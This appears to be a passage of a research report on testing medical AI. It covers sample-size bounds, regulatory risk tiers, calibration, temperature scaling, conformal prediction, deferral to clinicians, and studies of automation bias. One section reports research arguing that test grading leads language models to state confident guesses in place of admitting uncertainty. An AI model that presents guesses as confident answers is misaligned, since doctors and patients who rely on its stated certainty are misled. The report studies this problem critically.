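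### How many clean cases are enough

A test may find no errors of a rare kind even when the tool makes them. The number of cases tested limits what can be concluded from finding none.

If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

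(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = −3.0. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n.

A record of 300 cases without an error supports the claim that a system's error rate is under 1%, and 3,000 such cases support a claim of under 0.1%. A busy doctor may form an opinion after seeing only 30 cases without an error, which is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

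In the earlier example of a doctor who asks a language model for drug doses, looking up each dose is worthwhile unless fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. She would need to verify about 3,000 doses without finding a mistake before she could stop. If she found one mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 4.7/n, so she would need to verify roughly 4,700 doses in total, with no second mistake.

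The n must count only the cases that the claim covers. If only 60 of the 3,000 doses were for children, the clean record supports an error rate under 5% for children, far short of what she needs. For missed tumours, n is the number of patients with a tumour, not the number of scans. To claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of tumours, a hospital needs 300 patients with tumours and no misses, which means screening about 30,000 people if 1% have the disease. The rule also holds only if the checks would have caught an error and the tool stayed the same throughout, so the old count can't be used as proof for a materially updated version.

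### Trust as a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the idea of a contract to connect this kind of evidence to trust. They argue that a person always trusts an AI to do something specific, and that this should be made explicit. An AI is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract.

Trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, so an experiment can test whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, secretly make the model perform worse, and measure trust again. If trust hardly changes, it was based on something other than performance, such as an attractive interface.

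Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways that trust in an AI can become warranted. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the model's reasoning and judging it sound, as one might trust a doctor who cites good studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as one might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. They describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a capable model and test cases that resemble those the user will meet. A radiologist who can't follow the workings of a neural network can still have warranted trust in it if it has performed well in tests on patients like hers.

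The contract is a simplification. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) adopts it but acknowledges that it leaves out much of how trust works in human society. The simplification matters little for a tool with a written context of use, because that document already contains most of the contract.

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, turns the idea into three promises that a hospital could test:

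- Reliability means that the tool's stated probabilities are well calibrated. If accuracy or calibration moves materially away from the level measured at deployment, the hospital has the tool recalibrated or retrained, looks for the cause, and may suspend it.
- Scope and equity means that the developer states whom the tool is for and shows that it works across the relevant groups, such as men and women. If it starts to fail one group, the remedies include rewriting its documentation to exclude that group.
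- Shift and uncertainty means that the tool becomes less certain when its inputs are unfamiliar, and passes such cases to a person. If its measures of uncertainty depart from their earlier level, the developer retrains it, or the hospital verifies it again or suspends it.

The vendor supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance staff and clinical safety officer check it once a year and after any update or change in the patient population. Kelly intends the compact as a professional agreement, not a legal document, so it does not settle who is liable.

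Kelly's worked example is a prototype that screens referrals for depression and anxiety, tested on existing records of 1,068 patients of Denmark's online psychiatric service. Its stated probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Kelly suggests that the tool could decline to answer whenever its uncertainty is higher than in 95% of the validation cases. The demonstration of that third promise is weak. As the researchers added errors to the data, the uncertainty measure rose but accuracy stayed much the same, so rising uncertainty didn't show when the tool became unreliable. The measure, negative log-likelihood, also can't be calculated for a new patient because it requires the correct answer. A working version would need a different measure, such as predictive entropy, which Kelly also lists.

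The framework leaves most of the numbers to each hospital, and setting them takes some care. Suppose a hospital promises that fewer than 1% of doses are wrong and suspends the tool after any error in 300 checked answers. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% meets that standard, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in the 300 answers and being suspended. The hospital could check more answers or allow a few errors before suspending the tool, but either choice may keep a bad tool in use for longer.

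### How regulators scale the evidence to the risk

Regulators can't require a study of 30,000 patients for every piece of medical software, so they ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or when the software has more influence on the decision. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, set out the basic scheme in 2014. Category IV covers the software with the greatest impact on patients.

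| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that supplies background information about a critical condition is in category II, and software that diagnoses the condition is in category IV. The grid assigns these categories without considering the software's accuracy, and the category determines how much proof of accuracy to demand.

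The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on drug development uses a similar pair of factors. "Model influence" is how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how bad a wrong decision would be. In the FDA's first hypothetical case, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI alone to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI checks the volume in every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. That independent check lowers the model's influence, which reduces the risk to medium.

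A company with a high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria and give the FDA more detail. The draft doesn't convert "high" into a number of cases, and a company and the FDA could reasonably disagree about how much influence a model has. The FDA issued the document in January 2025 and still lists it as a draft. It excludes drug discovery, where a wrong prediction usually wastes laboratory time rather than harming a patient.

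The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for clinicians from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One of them rules out software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so the radiologist's tumour detector could never qualify. Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

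The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final but nonbinding guidance. The agency is now more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, and generally won't take action against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one is appropriate. The same analysis reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. That seems right, since a doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to read the references provided.

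Generative AI fits these schemes less well, because a tool that accepts any question has no fixed list of inputs to test. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, again grades risk by the consequences of relying on a wrong output and by what the software does. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no requirements. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

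The paper's more unusual proposal is to assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses physicians. The FDA describes a two-part competency assessment. Benchmarking, which resembles an examination, tests clinical knowledge and safe behaviour without patients. Clinical confirmation then tests performance under realistic conditions, with methods ranging from past patient records or a silent trial to a randomised study.

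Examiners can infer a lot about a medical student's other abilities from a few hundred questions, because people who can answer them usually share many other abilities. A language model might answer them all and then fail at something no medical student would get wrong. Clinical confirmation therefore matters more for a device than the comparison with physicians suggests, and the FDA has yet to decide how much to require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't say what testing each level of risk would require.

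The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit tools that keep changing, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and it works only if somebody withdraws the tool when monitoring shows that it performs badly. Lenz doubts that the agency will do this, since it has allowed for such a trade before but been reluctant to make it. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with conflicting advice.

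The FDA's predetermined change control plan already partly addresses updates. A manufacturer describes its intended modifications in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and doesn't release any that fail. A Senate discussion draft would go further and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

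The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act doesn't specify how a provider would show that this awareness changes what people do. This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

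## Whether the system's stated confidence can be believed

A test on past patients gives a tool's average accuracy, but a radiologist reading a scan wants to know how likely the tool's flag on that scan is to be right. Many systems state a confidence for each output, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, states one for each part of a prediction. If the number were right, she could use it as p in the decision rule. Somebody has to check it before she sees it, because she may not notice if it is wrong. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 26% to 29% of participants noticed an AI's miscalibrated confidence. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) found that AI advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 when it was miscalibrated.

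### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

Few outputs will share a confidence of exactly 83.7%, so testers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|.

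Suppose a language model answers 200 medical questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 78 right, and gives the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 12 and 0 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 points.

That average doesn't show that the gap is largest for the 90% answers, which a doctor is most tempted to accept without checking. If a mistake costs £20 and a check costs £3, a 10% chance of error means an expected loss of £2, so she would skip the check. But the true chance of error is 22%, which makes the expected loss £4.40, so she should have checked. Testers sometimes also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 12 points.

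The result also depends on how testers draw the bins. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about medical images, warns that ECE can be inadequate for severely overconfident models. If nearly every answer has a confidence above 95%, one bin holds almost all the cases and the others have too few to measure. The paper therefore adds a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of cases.

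A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have a tumour, software could print "1%" for everybody. Its ECE would be zero because the stated risk matches the actual rate, but the radiologist would learn nothing about whom to scan. Testers therefore also need to measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which the Michigan researchers used on the sepsis model. For stated confidence, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 50%.

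### Recalibration by temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. They suggest this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score by raising its confidence.

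The remedy they recommend works on the logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K possible answers, the probability of answer k is

exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

where T is the "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the logits are 4 for "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour". At T = 1 the stated confidence in a tumour is 98%, at T = 2 it is 88%, and at T = 4 it is 73%. Developers choose T in three steps:

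1. They take held-out cases with known answers.
2. They find the T that makes the network's probabilities fit those answers best. (Formally, it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability for the true answer.)
3. They divide the logits of every later case by that T.

On a set of images in 100 categories, this single number reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The answer with the highest logit still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. With two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence doesn't change either, so the tool gets no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The method also assumes that later cases come from the same population as the held-out ones.

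### Recent measurements on medical questions

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two language models on multiple-choice exam questions, 2,816 in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model, and Jais-adapted-7B-chat is a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic. Each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option.

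| Model and language | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 95% | 38.8 points | 6.8 points | 73% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 92% | 48.7 points | 3.5 points | 65% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 61% | 24.4 points | 4.2 points | 60% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 62% | 30.8 points | 4.2 points | 58% |

Qwen's confidence was above 99% on 69% of the English questions, and it was right on only 66% of those. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in all four settings, but Qwen needed temperatures of about 9 and 11. The AUROC has one column because Mariya computes it from the gap between the top two options' scores, and dividing every score by the temperature doesn't change the order of those gaps.

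The scaled Jais model has a lower ECE on English questions than the scaled Qwen model, but its confidence is almost as uninformative as that of the software that prints "1%" for everybody. After scaling, its confidence on 98% of the Arabic questions fell into two bins centred near 27% and 35%, roughly its overall accuracy, so the number barely helps a reader decide which answers to believe. Qwen's confidence on the English questions is much more useful despite the higher ECE. Language may explain little of the gap between the English and Arabic results, because the questions came from different exams.

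Models that answer questions about medical images have done worse. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that its best method cut the average ECE of LLaVA-1.5-med-7B from 44.3% to 26.2%. The AUROC rose from 49.5% to 55.1%, which is still close to chance. Molmo-7B, a general model, had an ECE of 27.7% without correction. The paper suggests that further training on medical data may harm calibration, though the two models also differ in other ways.

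All four are small models of about seven billion parameters, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the much larger models a doctor is likely to use. One figure per model is also not enough, because the reliability of a model's confidence can vary with clinical specialty and type of question, as it did in a 2026 comparison of ten open models by Testoni and Calixto, which Mariya cites.

### Conformal prediction

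Conformal prediction replaces the single answer and its percentage with a set of answers. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right one, say 90% of the time, and the method works as follows:

1. Take m held-out cases with known diagnoses.
2. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score marks a case that the model got badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold, q.
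4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no more than q.

With 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th score. If that is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure, 12% for a blood clot and 6% for a tumour, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

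The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, her score, which nobody knows yet, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than q and the set contains her true diagnosis. The model needn't be accurate or calibrated for this to work, but the old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that any of them could equally well have been the new one.

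The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 have ordinary lungs and 100 have had lung surgery. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the first group (95%) and 45 of the second (45%), they are right for 900 patients overall, which meets the guarantee even though they are wrong for more than half of the surgical patients. If the hospital then opens a surgical follow-up clinic and surgical patients become 40% of the total, overall coverage falls to 75%, because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each size of set, so sets with a single diagnosis can be wrong more than 10% of the time.

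The hospital could compute a separate threshold for surgical patients, if it has enough of them. A 90% threshold needs at least nine held-out cases, and with exactly nine it is the worst of the nine scores, which tends to make the prediction sets very large.

A poor model also produces large sets. In all 24 settings that Mariya tried, coverage came within 0.6 percentage points of its target. But to reach 90% coverage, Qwen's sets after scaling contained 63% of the options on average in English, and Jais's contained 89% in Arabic. Sets picked at random would need 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. For two-thirds of the Arabic questions, the Jais set contained every option, so it was certain to include the right answer but didn't help anyone choose it. A doctor can at least see that such a set is uninformative, which she could not tell from a single answer marked "62%".

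### Abstaining and deferring to a clinician

A tool can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. When Mariya counted only the 20% of English questions on which Qwen was most confident, its error rate dropped from 43.9% to 9.8%. Qwen would then make about 55 mistakes in 563 answers and leave the other 2,253 questions to a person. Abstention lowers the error rate more when the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays the same however many questions the tool declines.

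A simple cut-off on confidence also doesn't account for how accurate the clinician is. Suppose that on past scans where a tool gave a tumour a probability above 90%, it was right 85% of the time and radiologists were right 92% of the time. On scans where it gave a probability below 5%, it was right 99.5% of the time and radiologists 99%. If all errors mattered equally, the hospital should send the first group to a radiologist, despite the tool's high confidence, and could let the tool decide the second.

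In 2023 Google researchers published CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases at which scores to accept an AI's output and at which to defer to a clinician. For each past case it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The researchers tested it on existing records. In live use, clinicians who saw only the deferred cases might read them more or less accurately than when those cases were mixed with easy ones, and the rule would then need refitting. Under such a system, the AI also decides every case that isn't deferred.

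### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A tumour detector gives one score for each diagnosis, but a language model produces text, and there are several ways to assign a confidence score to that text.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities, so for a multiple-choice question a tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) extends this method to options of several tokens. It adjusts for length, since multiplying more probabilities together would otherwise make a long phrase look less likely than a short one.

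Confidence figures depend on the answer format. Jais often answered Arabic questions with the Arabic equivalent of the option letter. When Mariya counted only Latin letters, those letters accounted for less than half of the model's probability, and the chosen option changed on 35% of the questions, although accuracy fell by only about one point. Confidence is even harder to measure in free text, because the right advice about a drug can be worded in hundreds of ways, and a low probability for one wording doesn't make the advice doubtful.

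Asking the model how sure it is takes the least effort, and anyone can do it. But an answer such as "95% sure" is itself generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities or how often the model has been right. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey, lists this kind of self-evaluation among the ways to test calibration. Mariya describes a 2026 study by Abouzahir and colleagues, using the same Arabic benchmark, in which the models' stated confidence was negatively correlated with accuracy, so a reader who favoured the more confident answers would have done worse than one who ignored the confidence.

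A tester can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Such disagreement is a good warning that the model doesn't have the answer. But the method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. If seven of those ten answers had been 2, agreement would have given 70% confidence to a wrong answer. Repetition also multiplies the cost of running the model, and with free text somebody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

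For a fixed list of answers, recalibrated token probabilities seem the best starting point. For open questions, agreement among answers is probably safer to rely on than the model's stated confidence, which deserves little weight until it has been compared with outcomes. All three measures can be tested the same way, with bins and an AUROC.

### Why exams produce confident errors

Further training can make a language model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its first stage of training, on text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

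The first stage of training already produces mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't learn to because of how developers grade it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

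One proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question, give one point for a right answer and zero for no answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering at 80% confidence is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, answering at 95% is worth 0.5, and the break-even point is 90%. This is the decision threshold again, with the penalty as the loss from a false positive and the missed point for a right answer as the loss from a false negative. Test designers could set t very high for drug doses and low for meeting summaries.

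The argument explains well why developers who compete on test scores would end up with models that state guesses confidently. It is weaker evidence that the new grading would fix this, since the paper doesn't test whether a model trained under that grading makes fewer confident errors.

### When perfect calibration is not enough

A radiologist combines the AI's confidence with her own, and calibration doesn't guarantee that she can do this well. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

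The table shows how, using a version of their construction with invented numbers. Each filled cell represents 100 of the 600 patients and gives the number who have a tumour.

| Radiologist's own suspicion | AI states 40% | AI states 50% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. It gives 300 patients a score of 40%, and 120 of them have a tumour. The scores in the other columns also match the actual rates. The radiologist's suspicion is a fair guide too, since tumours become more common as it rises, from 20% to 50% to 60%. But when her suspicion is high, a tumour is likely at an AI score of 40% and unlikely at 50%. This could happen if a certain kind of harmless scar looked alarming to her and also raised the AI's score.

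If the two kinds of error are equally bad, she should act only in the three cells with 80 tumours, which gives 480 correct decisions. She would then have to act at 40% and hold back at 50%, which no sensible person would think of doing. If she treats higher scores as stronger evidence, the best she can do is act in the 50% cell as well, which gives 420 correct decisions.

The AI's scores are *aligned* with the user if the chance of a tumour never falls when either the AI's or the user's confidence rises and the other does not fall. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the radiologist's suspicion. The software would then show 20% or 80% in each cell, and following it would give all 480 correct decisions. To do this, the software needs the radiologist's level of suspicion before it shows her a number, and the hospital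 needs enough past cases at every level.

The evidence that alignment matters in practice is mixed. In the 2023 paper's data on four tasks, people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task on which the scores were best aligned. Four tasks are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers advise caution. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw a calibrated AI's probability of red, and could then revise their guess. In rounds where the first guess wasn't the best one, people in the better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

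However, the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, so those groups differed in more than how well the AI's scores fitted their own. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's cards and realigned only the AI's scores, which gained about 2 points. This reduced the largest violation only from 20 points to 12, so a more complete realignment might gain more.

Alignment could also make it easier to learn to use an AI. Someone with three levels of suspicion who uses an AI with ten possible scores has 30 combinations to learn about. If the scores are aligned, she needs to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of suspicion. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure this difference using "regret", the total benefit lost over T cases compared with always making the best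 decision. With H levels of human confidence and B possible AI scores, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple learning procedure keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI scores.

The result assumes that the user finds out the truth after every case, whatever she decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the culture results arrive will find out, but a radiologist who sends a patient home without a further scan may not. In that case she would learn much more slowly, however well the scores were aligned.

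## Why people rely too much or too little, and what corrects it

A radiologist with a well-tested tool, a calibrated probability and the right decision threshold can still accept the tool's wrong answers and reject its correct ones. Researchers have seen clinicians do both, sometimes in the same experiment. Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's reasoning and teaching doctors about its flaws, have had mixed results. Telling people how reliable the AI is likely to be on each case looks more promising, although few trials have tested it.

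### Following an AI that is wrong

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a strict measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The measure counts only cases in which someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Many experiments use a looser measure, comparing people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong.

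Dratsch and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls theirs the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

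| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no AI was involved. A real tool that misjudged 30% of mammograms, as these suggestions did, would probably not pass a silent trial. The figures therefore show how radiologists respond to a bad suggestion, but a hospital can't use them to predict how often its staff will make such errors.

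Smaller studies also suggest that inexperienced readers are the most likely to be misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When the AI falsely flagged one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians used a tool that marks possible signs of autism in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time when it was wrong, but these comparisons seem to rest on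 only about ten decisions.

Training in AI may not be enough to keep physicians from relying on it too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

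The physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the average score on each of those cases by about 28 points.

Some of that loss may come simply from the second group lacking correct advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice led physicians to give up the right diagnosis or they would have missed it anyway. It also had no untrained group, so we can't rule out that the course helped somewhat, but the trained physicians still did much worse with flawed advice.

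*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI's errors once they see what happens to their patients, in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

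The labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | Measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Right answer |
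|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Drug is useless (118 physicians) | Share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Drug is useless (118 physicians) | Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the second experiment, the physicians typically accepted the false labels and came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same in lay people.

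They concede that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, they knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the unequal doses better than the ratings, because the physicians could judge the drug from the recoveries alone.

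Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

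### Rejecting an AI that is right

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the opposite failure, relying too little on a model, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, lay participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well students would do on a business degree. Participants who had seen the model perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

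Other experiments have found the reverse in some groups. Leroy and colleagues cite a set of studies in which non-experts preferred an algorithm's decisions and experts did not. This can lead experts to miss correct answers. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept it, and they remained more confident than the others whether the AI was right or wrong.

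A doctor can also fail to benefit from an AI without distrusting it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did. Physicians and models have both had time to improve since then. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, though not clearly better than the AI alone.

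Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz identified the mistakes more precisely in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment with 180 radiologists. The radiologists stated probabilities, so the researchers could compare how much an AI prediction changed their estimates with how much it should have. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and the researchers attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray.

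An example shows why independence matters. Suppose a tumour is present in 400 of 1,000 scans that look suspicious to a radiologist. Her AI tool generally flags 90% of scans with a tumour and 10% of scans without one. She might expect it to flag 360 of the 400 scans with a tumour and 60 of the 600 without, so that a flag raises the chance of a tumour from 40% to 86%. But the harmless scars that look suspicious to her may also trigger the tool. If it flags 180 of the 600 instead of 60, a flag raises the chance to only 67%.

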